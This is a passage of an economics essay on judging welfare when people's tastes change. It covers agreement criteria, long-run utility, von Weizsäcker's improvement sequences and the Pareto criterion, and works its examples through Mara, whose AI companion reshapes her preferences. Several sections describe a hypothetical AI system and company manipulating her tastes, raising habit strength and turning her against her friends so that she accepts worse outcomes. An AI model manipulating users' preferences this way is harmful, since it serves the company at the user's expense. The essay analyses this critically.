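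But the change back also passes, because Ann could give the apple she regained to Ben. He would then have one of each, and she would keep the one apple she had. Scitovsky therefore required that a change pass the test and that the change back fail it. Like the agreement criterion, his double test judges a change from both its starting point and its end point, but these differ in who owns what rather than in what anyone wants. The double test also shares the agreement criterion's weakness over longer series of changes. In 1955 W. M. Gorman showed that it can be intransitive, so several changes that each pass it need not add up to an improvement.

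### Never choosing y when x is available

The best-known modern counterpart of the broad version applies to choices and comes from *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), a working paper published the following year in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The paper proposes a welfare standard for people whose choices are inconsistent. For example, a shopper may pay more for a bottle of wine after hearing a high number, or choose salad a day ahead but chips at the counter. Bernheim and Rangel call such influences ancillary conditions, meaning features of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner does not count as part of the outcome. Under their rule, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

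Some economists would say that the choice made a day ahead is the better guide, since the shopper is not yet tempted. Others would say that she can appreciate the chips properly only when they are in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel think choices alone can't settle which view is right, so they keep both choices and accept that the rule doesn't rank the salad against the chips.

They prove that their rule has no cycles, even if the person's choices follow no consistent ranking. Suppose the rule put a above b, b above c, and c above a, and she were offered all three. She couldn't take b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But she has to take one of them, so the cycle is impossible.

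The argument assumes that the economist knows, or can predict, what she would choose from all three. Bernheim and Rangel show that without this knowledge, the rule can produce a circular ranking. In their example, a person picks a from a and b, b from b and c, and c from a and c, so the rule ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a. Once the economist learns that she picks a when all three are available, he can no longer rank c above a, and the ranking is no longer circular.

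The narrow version of the agreement criterion leaves out this kind of information. The adviser compared the places two at a time and never asked which of the three the woman would choose with one set of tastes. With her city tastes, she would choose the coast when the village was also available, and that is enough to rule out ranking the village above the coast.

If each set of tastes is a consistent ranking, and the economist applies every set to every group of options, Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives the same verdicts as the broad version. They also show that any rule that makes a comparison theirs doesn't must overrule some of the person's choices, by leaving something she would choose out of the set of best options. So an economist who wants a verdict between S and T has to overrule either the tastes that would lead Mara to choose S or the tastes that would lead her to choose T.

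It's debatable whether a change of taste is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel would include hunger in the description of the outcome instead, because a meal is a different experience for a hungry person. One test they suggest for including a condition there is whether it concerns only the experience and would stay the same if a planner made the choice for her. By that test, Mara's fondness for the companion looks much like hunger, since she would enjoy her sessions just as much if somebody else had booked them.

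But if the economist includes her tastes in the outcomes, then "T with the later tastes" and "T with the earlier tastes" are different outcomes, and he can no longer use her rankings of S and T to compare these outcomes. If he leaves her tastes out, he can compare S and T again, but he misses any benefit from coming to enjoy things more, which Fisher and McGowan wanted to count in the debate about advertising.

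### A veto for manufactured preferences

The agreement criterion ranks fewer pairs of options the more the preferences it covers differ. Mara's utility is again F + wC, where w is ½ in her earlier tastes and 2 in her later ones. Bernheim and Rangel use a function of this form for a person whose choices depend on an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. They show that an economist need only check the two ends of the range of w, because if x beats y at both ends, it also beats y everywhere in between.

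| Range of w consulted | P or S? | P or T? | S or T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ to ¾ | P | P | S |
| ½ to 2 | P | P | no verdict |
| ½ to 3 | P | no verdict | no verdict |
| ¼ to 3 | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

When her tastes barely change, the economist can rank all three months. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their standard approaches the ordinary one as the inconsistencies shrink. This is reassuring for a shopper who has heard a number, since the effect is often modest, but less so when a company is trying to make the change as large as it can.

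Suppose the company that runs the companion wants Mara to have T. With a w of 2, she still prefers P, by 30 to 29, so the agreement criterion counts against the company. If the company influences her until w reaches 3, T scores 41 and P scores 40, and the criterion no longer counts against it. The company changed the result by influencing her more, without improving T.

The AI system can't make this method rank T above P just by changing what she wants, because her earlier preferences would also have to favour T, and they favour P. At most, changing her later preferences prevents a verdict here. This is an advantage over judging by later preferences alone, which any sufficiently strong influence can change.

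Blocking a verdict of loss is often enough, though. When Mara's friends stopped calling and she stopped caring about them, one extra session was enough to make her better off by her later tastes, although she was much worse off by her earlier ones. The agreement criterion therefore doesn't count the change as an improvement, but because of the extra session, it doesn't count it as a loss either.

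On the narrow version, a company could escape criticism just by making people content. If every outcome leads a person to prefer that outcome to all others, then the preferences induced by x favour x and those induced by y favour y, so no circles arise and the narrow version yields no verdict.

The broad version is even more vulnerable, because it covers preferences that a system could induce but hasn't. If an AI system could give Mara any positive w, the economist could say that one month was better than another only if it had more evenings or more sessions and no less of the other. If the system could also turn her against her friends, the economist couldn't say even that. With a utility of C − 2F, she would score P at −10 and a month with 9 evenings and 9 sessions at −9. On the broad version, the more persuasive a system is, the fewer comparisons economists can make for anyone it could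 reach, including people who have never used it.

Green and Hojman model inconsistent choices as compromises between conflicting preferences that a person holds at once, and they count an outcome as better only if all of these preferences favor it. Bernheim and Rangel report a related problem, that this standard doesn't always match ordinary welfare economics even when the person's choices are perfectly consistent.

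One remedy is to exclude some choices from the evidence, which Bernheim and Rangel allow, possibly including those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the person. If an economist excludes Mara's later preferences as the product of manipulation, he is back to judging by her preferences at a single date. For the boy whose school turned him into a reader, he would have to exclude the earlier preferences instead, because the boy's taste for video games would otherwise block any finding that the school had done him good. To treat the two cases differently, the economist has to judge the influences themselves, which the agreement test was meant to avoid. Bernheim and Rangel ask economists to state such judgments openly and support them with objective criteria where they can.

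It also matters what people do when there is no verdict. If a company may change its users' preferences only when their earlier and later preferences agree that the result is better, Mara is protected because there is no verdict between S and T, but the same requirement would stop the school. If a regulator may step in only when both sets of preferences agree that the company has made users worse off, the company remains free to act when there is no verdict. An AI training objective called ParetoUD requires agreement before the system departs from its default of doing nothing, so the choice of default matters there too. When a policy affects a whole society, each additional person adds preferences that can block a comparison.

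### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Agreement between earlier and later preferences may not mean much. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to flood the country with foreign goods and people, and hopes this will end a way of life it considers backward. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to favour the bridge. The observer has only the people's preferences and their reasons to go on, and those reasons conflict.

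Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each scores winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and being killed at −5, and each believes he has at least an 85 per cent chance of winning. At 85 per cent, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each, so both prefer to fight. They can't both be right about their chances, and if they had similar beliefs, at least one would back out. Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto criterion only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities.

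A person can disagree with her earlier self in the same way. Suppose Mara is considering a lifetime subscription to the companion, which will either bring her closer to her friends or drive them away. At first she wants to keep her friends. She scores becoming closer at 1, losing them at −5 and not subscribing at 0, and she is 85 per cent sure that the companion will bring them closer. Later she finds her friends a burden. She scores losing them at 1 and becoming closer at −5, and she is 85 per cent sure that the companion will drive them away. The subscription has an expected value of 0.1 both earlier and later, so by the agreement criterion she should subscribe.

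This agreement is as spurious as the duellists', but it is easier to correct. The later Mara has used the companion for some time, so she probably has better evidence about what it does to friendships, whereas neither duellist has better evidence than the other. If her later estimate is sound, an economist can apply it to both sets of tastes. The subscription is then worth 0.15 × 1 − 0.85 × 5 = −4.1 by her earlier tastes and still 0.1 by her later ones, so the two no longer agree.

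Mongin also shows that people can agree on a probability and all be wrong. Two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn with a few white balls and many black ones. Each says that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer should conclude that it is even, because each would say this only if she had drawn a white ball and assumed that the other had drawn a black one, so both balls must be white. They are wrong because neither knows what the other has seen. This is less of a worry for one person over time. Mara normally remembers what she saw earlier, so her later belief already takes it into account.

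Agreement on the facts does not fully remove the problem. In another version of Mongin's story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The group he calls the cynics want the first result but dislike the second, because they fear that the poor will then demand more political power. The sentimentalists want the second and regret the first. Both groups support the bridge because they think the good outweighs the bad, but they disagree about which result is good.

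Something similar could happen to Mara. Suppose she can move to the town where her sister lives, but would lose touch with her friends. At first she values having her sister nearby at 6 and losing her friends at −4, so the move is worth 2. After a year with the companion, losing her friends would be a relief, so she values it at 5, but she now values having her sister nearby at −2, so the move is worth 3. She prefers to move both times, even though she has changed her mind about every reason for and against it.

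An adviser who doesn't know which tastes Mara will end up with still has some reason to recommend the move, because Mara will be glad of it either way, though perhaps for different reasons. Unlike the people in Mongin's story, who are judging what should become of their whole country, Mara is judging her own life, where it matters more that she will be satisfied with the result. On a theory that equates welfare with satisfied preferences, her reasons may not matter at all.

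They do matter if preferences are only evidence of what is good for her. Perhaps she was right at first that losing her friends would be bad for her, and is now right that living near her sister would be a strain. The move is then worth −6 (−4 from her earlier tastes and −2 from her later ones), although she prefers it at both dates. If the company deliberately made her tired of her friends, the case for moving rests on her earlier preferences alone.

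The agreement on P over S is much more solid. At both dates Mara thinks evenings with friends and sessions with the companion are good, and her view changes only on how many of one are worth giving up for the other.

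## Can a long-run preference rank outcomes when tastes keep changing?

Tastes often change a little every month, so a person may go through dozens of sets of preferences, which will rarely all agree. But if her circumstances stay the same, the changes may shrink until her behaviour settles. Some economists have hoped to infer a single long-run preference from this settled behaviour and judge outcomes by it.

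### How a habit settles

In a common model of habit, a person's utility in a given month is

u = Σ aᵢ log(xᵢ − bᵢ), where bᵢ = βᵢ × last month's xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the amount of good i that she consumes, and the weights aᵢ, which add up to 1, measure how much she cares about each good. The habit bᵢ is the amount she has come to take for granted, so only consumption above it adds to her utility. The strength of the habit is βᵢ, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

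At the start of a month her habits are already fixed. She spends her budget best when one more pound would add the same utility whichever good she spent it on. A pound spent on good i, at price pᵢ, adds aᵢ / [pᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)], so her spending above habit, pᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), has to be proportional to aᵢ. In effect she pays for her habits first and then divides the remaining money, R, according to the weights:

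pᵢxᵢ = pᵢbᵢ + aᵢR.

Once her consumption has settled, she buys the same amount every month, so bᵢ = βᵢxᵢ. Putting this into the equation gives

pᵢxᵢ = R × aᵢ / (1 − βᵢ).

R is the same for every good, so her spending shares are proportional to aᵢ / (1 − βᵢ). Someone with no habits, whose utility was always Σ [aᵢ / (1 − βᵢ)] log xᵢ, would buy the same things. Economists call this function a long-run utility function.

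Suppose Mara now has 120 free hours a month to divide between sessions with her AI companion and time with her friends. She gives both a weight of 0.5. Sessions are habit-forming, with β = 0.5, and time with friends is not, with β = 0. In the first month she has no habit and spends 60 hours on each. In the second she takes 30 hours of sessions for granted and splits the other 90 evenly, for a total of 75 hours of sessions and 45 with friends. In the third month sessions rise to 78.75 hours. They level off at 80 hours, with the gap shrinking to a quarter of its size each month, which leaves 40 hours with friends. We can write this long-run outcome as (80, 40). The formula gives the same answer, because the long-run weights are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for sessions and 0.5 for friends, a ratio of two to one.

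Her tastes at the start and end of this process rank months differently. Adding logarithms ranks months in the same order as multiplying the amounts, so we can score a month as (C − h) × F, where C is hours of sessions, F is hours with friends and h is her habit in hours. With no habit, the month (C, F) = (60, 60) scores 3,600 and (80, 40) scores 3,200. With the final habit of 40 hours, (60, 60) scores 1,200 and (80, 40) scores 1,600. The long-run utility function ranks months by C² × F, which is 216,000 for (60, 60) and 256,000 for (80, 40), so it ranks the two months in the same order as her final tastes.

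The long-run function is good at predicting what Mara will do. Suppose the company starts charging, and she has to work an extra hour of overtime to pay for each hour of sessions, so its price doubles. She cuts her sessions from 80 hours to 50 in the first month and to 42.5 in the second, and eventually settles at 40. The long-run function predicts that final figure without information about her habits when the price rose. An economist who knew only her tastes at the time would have expected her to stop at 50.

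### Pollak's two objections

Von Weizsäcker proposed in 1971 that a long-run utility function could serve as a basis for welfare economics. He had proved a theorem for two goods, and he conjectured that such a function existed more generally. Pollak (1976), in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, gave a counterexample. He studied people whose habits grow in proportion to past consumption, as Mara's do, and whose spending on each good rises linearly with their budget. He showed that a long-run utility function exists for them if and only if their settled demand could have come from an additive utility function, one that adds up a separate term for each good.

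Mara's utility is additive, with one term for sessions and one for friends, so her habits affect her settled demand only by changing the weights. The problem is harder when one good alters the value of another, as milk does for someone who mostly wants it in her coffee. A utility function can exist only if a rise in the price of coffee affects the demand for milk exactly as much as a rise in the price of milk affects the demand for coffee, once we compensate the buyer for lost purchasing power. If coffee is habit-forming and milk isn't, habit can increase the long-run response of one more than that of the other. There may then be no fixed ranking that would produce what she buys in the long run.

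The other objection applies even when the function exists. Easterlin, Pollak and Wachter (1980), in *Toward a More General Economic Model of Fertility Determination*, distinguish conditional preferences, which rank a person's present options given her past, from unconditional preferences, which also rank different pasts. Pollak first used these terms for tastes that depend on prices. In Mara's case, a conditional preference ranks (60, 60) against (80, 40) given a habit of 40 hours. An unconditional preference would also determine whether she is better off at (60, 60) with a habit of 30 hours or at (80, 40) with a habit of 40.

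Their example is a world in which every woman wants as many children as her parents had. A woman with one sibling has two children, and a woman with two siblings has three. Each gets what she wants, and their choices can't show which of them is better off. We can rescale either woman's utility, just as we halved and doubled Mara's later scores.

The same freedom affects the comparison of Mara's months. If a habit is a burden, because it makes her take for granted what she used to enjoy, we could measure her welfare as (C − h) × F. But a habit might also be a kind of skill that helps her get more out of the month as a whole, and her welfare might then be h × (C − h) × F. Since h is fixed in any one month, multiplying by it doesn't change her ranking of the options, so both measures predict the same choices every month. But once her habit has settled, she is better off at (60, 60) by the burden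 measure, with 1,800 against 1,600 at (80, 40), and better off at (80, 40) by the skill measure, with 64,000 against 54,000.

The long-run utility function always agrees with the skill measure about settled months, but Mara's monthly choices don't support that measure over the burden measure. She reaches (80, 40) because each month she does the best she can with the habit she has, without considering the habit she is creating. If she could see the whole process in advance, she might plan around it (Pollak studied such planning in 1968). On the burden measure, she would then hold her sessions at 60 hours.

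An economist might ask people for their unconditional preferences. Easterlin and colleagues consider a question suggested by Amartya Sen, whether someone would rather be person A in one situation or person B in another, taking on that person's tastes. They note that the answer may depend on the respondent's background. If people can't set aside how they grew up, Easterlin and colleagues recommend comparing direct reports of happiness or falling back on general assumptions about human nature, which they admit are often questionable. Mara's answers would raise the same doubt as her willingness to pay for the companion's influence did.

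Pollak (1978), in *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis*, suggested that economists use unconditional preferences to judge welfare when tastes change. Bhatt, Ogaki and Yaguchi (2017) summarise his proposal in *Introducing Virtue Ethics into Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences* and agree that it gives economists a fixed yardstick, but they object that it ignores whether some preferences are better to have than others. A child might consider all the future harms of smoking and still want to smoke, and a parent could reasonably wish that the child did not want to. They therefore propose making a separate moral evaluation of people's tastes and weighing it against people's welfare.

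### Improvements one step at a time

Von Weizsäcker returned to his programme in 2005, extended it in 2013, and made it the subject of an open-access book in 2024. He asks whether a person can get from one outcome to another through changes that she welcomes at each step, and whether she could also return through such changes. He does not look for an unconditional preference. In his view, theories that give people fixed preferences over their own preferences only bring back the assumption of fixed tastes at a higher level.

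This requires some regularity in how tastes change. He defines the preferences induced by a basket of goods as the tastes a person would eventually have if she consumed that basket forever. Her preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers basket y to basket x with the tastes induced by x, she also prefers y with the tastes induced by y. With adaptive preferences, someone who lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris still prefers Paris after she has moved there. Fixed preferences meet this condition trivially.

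The definition allows a person who lives in Berlin to prefer Berlin, even if she would have preferred Paris had she lived there. It only rules out preferring to move and then regretting the move once her tastes have adjusted. It also covers more than sour grapes, since a gourmet whose tastes become more expensive every year may have adaptive preferences too.

An improvement sequence is a series of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the one before, judged by the tastes she has when she makes the change. The 2013 paper mostly uses the "class-room model", in which tastes adjust fully to each basket before the next change. For Mara, this means her habit is always half the session hours in her previous basket.

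Suppose she has settled at (60, 60), with a habit of 30 hours, and someone offers her (91, 29). She refuses, because it scores 61 × 29 = 1,769 and her present month scores 1,800. But she would accept (70, 46), which scores 1,840 and leaves her 4 hours to spare. Once she has settled there, her habit is 35 hours, and (91, 29) scores 1,624 while her current month scores 1,610. She now accepts (91, 29), so she reaches in two steps the month she refused when it was offered directly.

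On von Weizsäcker's approach, this counts in favour of (91, 29) as long as no sequence of improvements leads from there back to (60, 60). No such sequence exists, because every improvement sequence in this model raises C² × F, which goes from 216,000 at (60, 60) to 225,400 and then to 240,149 at (91, 29).

Von Weizsäcker connects such sequences with welfare through what he calls the Improvement Axiom. It states that people prefer an improvement sequence to staying at its starting point, provided they expect that improvements will never lead them back there. They know their tastes will change, though they may not know how. He considers this a rather weak assumption, and it is the only place where his theory compares outcomes across different tastes.

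The axiom is plausible for someone whose income rises every year. She would hardly turn down a raise because she expects to get used to better food. But in Mara's case the axiom is a stronger assumption than it looks. If she knows at (60, 60) that accepting (70, 46) will lead to (91, 29), where she will stay for the rest of her life, her present tastes give her a reason to refuse. She would enjoy one slightly better month and then spend decades in a situation she now ranks below (60, 60). Under the axiom, she prefers the sequence anyway. Many smokers wanted every cigarette when they lit it, but would have refused the first if they had foreseen the whole sequence.

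Von Weizsäcker has a partial reply. He thinks people can't foresee their future tastes in any detail, which is one reason he compares the present only with the past when judging whether something is an improvement. That seems right for most of life, but it is less convincing when a company has watched thousands of users go from (60, 60) to (91, 29) and knows where the next one is heading.

### Why the improvements never lead back

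Von Weizsäcker's first theorem states that improvement sequences never return to their starting point if preferences are adaptive and three other conditions hold. Continuity means that a preference for one basket over another survives small enough changes in the baskets or in the person's tastes. Non-satiation means that the person prefers a basket with more of everything. Regularity means that, for any two sets of tastes, the indifference curves through the same basket either coincide or meet only at that basket. An indifference curve joins baskets that a person ranks equally.

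Conversely, his second theorem assumes that improvement sequences never circle back and that a person's settled purchases depend only on prices and her budget, not on her initial tastes. Given continuity and non-satiation, it follows that her preferences are adaptive and that a long-run utility function V exists. V is higher for y than for x if and only if some improvement sequence leads from x to y.

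This gives the long-run function a meaning it lacked in Pollak's analysis, where it only described demand. It also suggests what goes wrong in cases like his counterexample. If purchases settle as the theorem requires and the other conditions hold, but no utility function fits those purchases, then some sequence of improvements must lead back to its starting point.

Mara settles at (80, 40) even if she begins with 100 hours of sessions, since she then drops to 85 and continues toward 80. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that other people may settle at different places depending on where they began, and that they can end up with a basket that is better than anything nearby but not the best available. The second theorem doesn't cover them. He also hasn't shown that the first theorem's conditions are enough when tastes change continuously, so for that case he assumes that preferences are "smoothly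 adaptive".

The full proofs are long, but he gives a short one for the case where we can compare utility across tastes. It assumes that people get the most utility from a basket when they have the tastes it induces. Moving to a preferred basket raises a person's utility, and getting used to it then raises her utility further or leaves it unchanged. Each move therefore leaves her with higher utility than before, so she can't return to where she began.

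Mara's skill measure fits this assumption exactly. For any number of hours C, h × (C − h) is highest when the habit h is half of C, and C hours of sessions produce that habit. The burden measure doesn't fit, because a larger habit always lowers the score. The table shows both measures at each of her two steps.

| Stage | Sessions, friends | Habit | Burden measure | Skill measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
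| Settled at the start | 60, 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 54,000 |
| Just after the first step | 70, 46 | 30 | 1,840 | 55,200 |
| Once she is used to it | 70, 46 | 35 | 1,610 | 56,350 |
| Just after the second step | 91, 29 | 35 | 1,624 | 56,840 |
| Once she is used to it | 91, 29 | 45.5 | 1,319.5 | 60,037 |

Mara gains at every stage on the skill measure. On the burden measure, she gains a little from each step but loses more as she gets used to it, so she finishes far below where she started. The general theorem doesn't need the comparison across tastes that the short proof uses, and its conclusion that she never gets back to (60, 60) through improvements is true on both measures. But her welfare may still fall along a path that never returns to its starting point. The claim that she is better off has to come from the Improvement Axiom, and that claim is false on the burden measure.

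The theorem must also account for the woman who moved from the city to the coast, to the village and back to the city, wanting each move. Her preferences are adaptive because she still favours each new place over the last once she has settled there. Von Weizsäcker uses an example with the same structure to show that adaptiveness alone does not rule out such a cycle.

With two goods, regularity excludes such a cycle. If any two indifference curves through a basket cross only there, we can line up all of a person's tastes by how strongly they favour one good over the other, and her choice between two baskets can change only once along the line. So if two sets of tastes favour one basket and a third favours the other, the third cannot lie between the first two. In the cycle, the coast tastes differ from the other two when she compares the city with the village, the city tastes differ when she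 compares the village with the coast, and the village tastes differ when she compares the coast with the city. None of the three could then lie between the other two, which is impossible if all three are on a line.

With more than two goods, regularity must include a further condition. Roughly, if a person can improve her way from x to z through some y, she can also do so through a mixture of x and z.

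But a city, a village and a coast are not amounts of two goods, and there may be nothing halfway between them. Regularity then has no curves to apply to, and continuity holds automatically because there are no small changes. Von Weizsäcker noted in 2005 that his theorem does not carry over directly even to goods that come only in whole numbers. His theory suits hours, income and food much better than a choice of religion, career or spouse, where changing tastes matter most.

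He also offers evidence that preferences are adaptive. His theory implies that, over periods long enough to even out hunger and the wish for variety, people want more of a good now if they consumed more of it in the past. Many studies of consumer demand have found this pattern, and we would expect it from Mara. The findings support his account of how demand changes, but they are much weaker support for his account of welfare, since they fit both the burden measure and the skill measure. Stigler and Becker's listeners, whose tastes never change, would also show this pattern as they became more skilled at listening.

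### Preference entrepreneurs

If people tend to favour what they are used to, majorities will often vote to keep things as they are. Von Weizsäcker sees this as an argument for markets. He describes "preference entrepreneurs", who carry out projects that most people would reject beforehand but endorse once their tastes have adjusted. A new product is the typical case. The entrepreneur needs only enough early customers to keep going, not a majority.

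He uses potatoes as an example of habit. The kings of Prussia had to work hard to get their subjects to eat them, partly by force. After the kings succeeded, Prussians chose potatoes over other staple foods.

People's endorsement of such a project afterwards is weak evidence that it did them good, even within his own theory. Suppose again that Mara has settled at (60, 60), and a company could get her to either (91, 29) or (100, 20). She would reject both beforehand, because they score 1,769 and 1,400 on her current preferences, while (60, 60) scores 1,800. After adapting to either one, she would prefer it to (60, 60). But only (91, 29) is an improvement by the long-run function, scoring 240,149 compared with 216,000 for (60, 60). The other option, (100, 20), scores 200,000, and a series of small improvements would lead her from there back to (60, 60).

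An economist who accepts von Weizsäcker's approach therefore has to estimate the long-run function from how people's purchases settle after prices and incomes change. Asking people whether they are glad of a project can't show that it made them better off. The estimate may be possible for potatoes, but nobody has the data for a product that has only just appeared, and by the time they do, the product will already have changed people's tastes.

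Viktor Vanberg, whom von Weizsäcker cites for the term "normative individualism", makes a more basic criticism of the project. He thinks changing tastes are a problem for welfare economists because they judge social arrangements by how far those arrangements satisfy people's preferences, and so need a fixed measure. In his view, respecting individuals means giving authority to what they choose and agree to. On this view, an economist who uses a function V to declare Mara better off has replaced her judgment with his own, even though he built V from her behaviour.

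This criticism applies more strongly to the Prussian kings than to the ordinary entrepreneur, whose customers at least chose to buy. Von Weizsäcker could answer that he wants preferences to represent free choice, and that someone still has to decide which laws and public projects leave people with better choices. But Mara may have agreed only to try a chatbot, which doesn't obviously mean she agreed to have her tastes remade, and V doesn't distinguish between the two.

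### When the system moves the tastes

To keep the model simple, von Weizsäcker assumes that only a person's own past consumption influences her preferences. This is a fair description of a companion that is available when Mara wants it and changes her preferences only through her habit of using it, but not of a system that can also choose how its sessions affect her.

For instance, a company could make the sessions more habit-forming and raise β from ½ to ¾. Mara's long-run weights would then be 2 for sessions and ½ for friends, and she would settle at (96, 24). Her old long-run function, C² × F, ranks (80, 40) above (96, 24), by 256,000 to 221,184. The new one, C⁴ × F, reverses the ranking. Both functions satisfy the theorems, so if the economist estimates V after the redesign, he will find that Mara's long-run preference favors the redesigned product. The theory treats how her tastes respond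 to consumption as a fact about her, but here the company has chosen it.

A system that can shift her tastes without changing what she consumes causes more trouble. She starts again at her original month S (12 evenings, 4 sessions), with utility F + wC. While she is still at S, the system raises w from ½ to 2. She now prefers a month with no evenings and 11 sessions, and takes it. The system then lowers w back to ½. Her 11 sessions are now worth only 5.5, so she exchanges them for a month with 6 evenings and no sessions, which is worth 6. She preferred each new month when she switched to it, but she ends up with half her original evenings and no sessions.

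Her tastes meet all the conditions throughout, since her preferences are continuous, she always wants more of both goods, and her indifference lines for different values of w cross only once. But the definition of adaptive preferences requires each basket to induce a fixed set of tastes, and S no longer does, because she had w = ½ there at first and w = 2 later.

In 2005 von Weizsäcker described a person with "anti-adaptive" preferences, who values things less once she has them. She can therefore be led through a series of swaps, each of which she prefers at the time, back to where she started. He regarded such people as exceptions. But an AI system that benefits when its users keep changing their minds could give anyone the same weakness while it influenced her, by making her dissatisfied with each thing soon after she got it.

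The theory could be preserved by treating the system's messages as goods, as Becker and Murphy did with advertisements. Mara's consumption would then include everything the companion tells her, so her tastes would again depend on what she consumes. But she doesn't buy messages at a known price in the amounts she wants, so she has no long-run demand for them from which to estimate V. Non-satiation would also imply that a month with more of everything is better for her, even if that includes more of the messages that make her dissatisfied with her friends.

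Von Weizsäcker has sketched another extension, in which people's tastes also respond to what others consume. He believes his results carry over if those influences are adaptive too, and if people don't mind their neighbours gaining much more than they do. That would cover a fashion that spreads because people get used to what they see around them. But a companion, unlike a neighbour's new car, can adjust to Mara's reactions, trying one message after another until her tastes move the way the company wants.

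Researchers could test how well the theory fits a given product by randomly assigning users to versions of a companion that differ only in what it says, while keeping their hours of use the same. If the users' tastes don't drift apart, habit probably explains most of the change in their tastes, and an economist can at least estimate a long-run function. If they do drift apart, the same hours of use have produced different tastes, so there is no single long-run function to estimate.

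## Why can the Pareto criterion become ill-defined?

An outcome x is a Pareto improvement on y if somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y. When outcomes change what people want, the statement "x is a Pareto improvement on y" is incomplete until the economist specifies a preference profile, just as "the shop is on the left" is incomplete until we know which way somebody is facing.

### Four profiles for one comparison

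Suppose Mara has her earlier tastes (2F + C) whenever she lives in S, where she spends 12 evenings with friends and has 4 sessions with her AI companion. She has her later tastes (F + 2C) whenever she lives in T, where she spends 5 evenings with friends and has 12 sessions with the companion. An economist judging whether outcome x is better for her than outcome y can use the preferences x would give her, those y would give her, both, or every set of preferences she might come to have.

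| Preferences consulted | Is T better than S? | Is S better than T? |
|---|---|---|
| Those x induces | yes | yes |
| Those y induces | no | no |
| Both | no | no |
| All she might come to have | no | no |

Living in S, Mara prefers S by 28 to 22. Living in T, she prefers T by 29 to 20. If the economist judges each move by the preferences she would have after it, each outcome is an improvement on the other, so neither is Pareto efficient. If he uses the preferences she has before the move, neither outcome improves on the other, so both are efficient when these are her only options. He gets opposite answers from the same facts about her. The results are reversed for a woman who prefers Paris while in Berlin and Berlin while in Paris. Both cities are efficient by the preferences she would have after moving, and neither is by the preferences she has before.

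The agreement criterion requires every set of preferences to favour x. Under this criterion, a move and its reverse cannot both count as improvements, but S and T remain unranked. Mandler describes a Pareto test of this kind as economists' natural answer once they have split an inconsistent person into several agents and must decide whose preferences prevail.

An economist can avoid the ambiguity by saying which preference profile he means. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (2021), in *Biased preferences equilibrium*, model a situation in which people's preferences adjust, instead of prices, until their choices are compatible. Everyone then has the best option open to him according to his adjusted preferences, so calling the result efficient by those preferences would tell us little. They therefore also ask whether it is efficient by people's fundamental preferences, and call this "pre-efficiency".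 The term specifies which preferences are used to judge efficiency, but it doesn't show that they are the right ones to use.

### Two improvements that add up to a loss

Judging each change by the preferences people hold when it takes place is not enough, because a series of changes can lead to a worse outcome even if everyone agrees to every step.

Mara starts at P, with 10 evenings and 10 sessions. Someone offers her Q, with 15 evenings and 2 sessions. By her earlier tastes Q scores 32 and P scores 30, so she accepts. The system then shifts her tastes to F + 2C, and someone offers her R, with 5 evenings and 9 sessions. By her later tastes R scores 23 and Q scores 19, so she accepts again.

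R has fewer evenings and fewer sessions than P, and P scores higher than R by both her earlier tastes (30 to 19) and her later tastes (30 to 23). She would have avoided R if she had kept either set of tastes throughout. With the earlier tastes she would have taken Q and refused R, and with the later ones she would have refused Q.

When preferences are fixed, a series of Pareto improvements can't end in a loss, because no step moves anyone down their own ranking. This reasoning doesn't apply to Mara, because her steps were improvements by two different rankings. Von Weizsäcker's conditions for ruling out circular improvements don't apply either, since the system changed her tastes independently of what she consumed.

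In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel quote a milder case from Pollak, in which a nonsmoker becomes a heavy smoker through small increases. He wants each increase at the time, though he would have refused to start at three packs a day. Once his tastes have changed, the smoker may at least prefer his new state to the old one, whereas Mara's new state is worse than the one she left by both her earlier and her later tastes.

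With two people, the same steps can hide a transfer from one to the other. Suppose Mara and Ben have a baby, so only one can go out on any evening, and they share 20 evenings out and 20 companion sessions a month. Ben's utility is 3F + 2C and never changes.

| Month | Mara (F, C) | Ben (F, C) | Mara, earlier tastes | Mara, later tastes | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
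| Q | 15, 2 | 5, 18 | 32 | 19 | 51 |
| R | 5, 9 | 15, 11 | 19 | 23 | 67 |

Ben gains from both swaps, and Mara prefers each one when she makes it, so both are Pareto improvements at the time. Together they transfer 5 evenings and 1 session from Mara to Ben. In one step, this transfer would not be a Pareto improvement, and justifying it would require weighing Ben's gain against Mara's loss. Each of the two swaps still meets the Pareto criterion because Mara's tastes changed between them.

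The criterion also gives each person a veto, but influencing a person's tastes can remove it. Suppose the couple start at S, which leaves Ben with 8 evenings and 16 sessions, while T would leave him with 15 and 8. Ben prefers T, by 61 to 56, but Mara, with her earlier tastes, prefers S, so the move isn't a Pareto improvement. If her tastes were fixed, Ben would have to offer her better terms. If the companion shifts her tastes first, she agrees to T as it stands, so a company that needs everyone's consent has to influence only the people who object.

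### Where the welfare theorems need fixed preferences

The ambiguity matters beyond single exchanges because economists use the Pareto criterion to judge whole economies. According to the First Welfare Theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if three conditions hold. Everything that matters to people must have a price, including the effects they have on one another. Everyone must take prices as given. And whatever a person buys, there must be some small change to her purchases that she would prefer.

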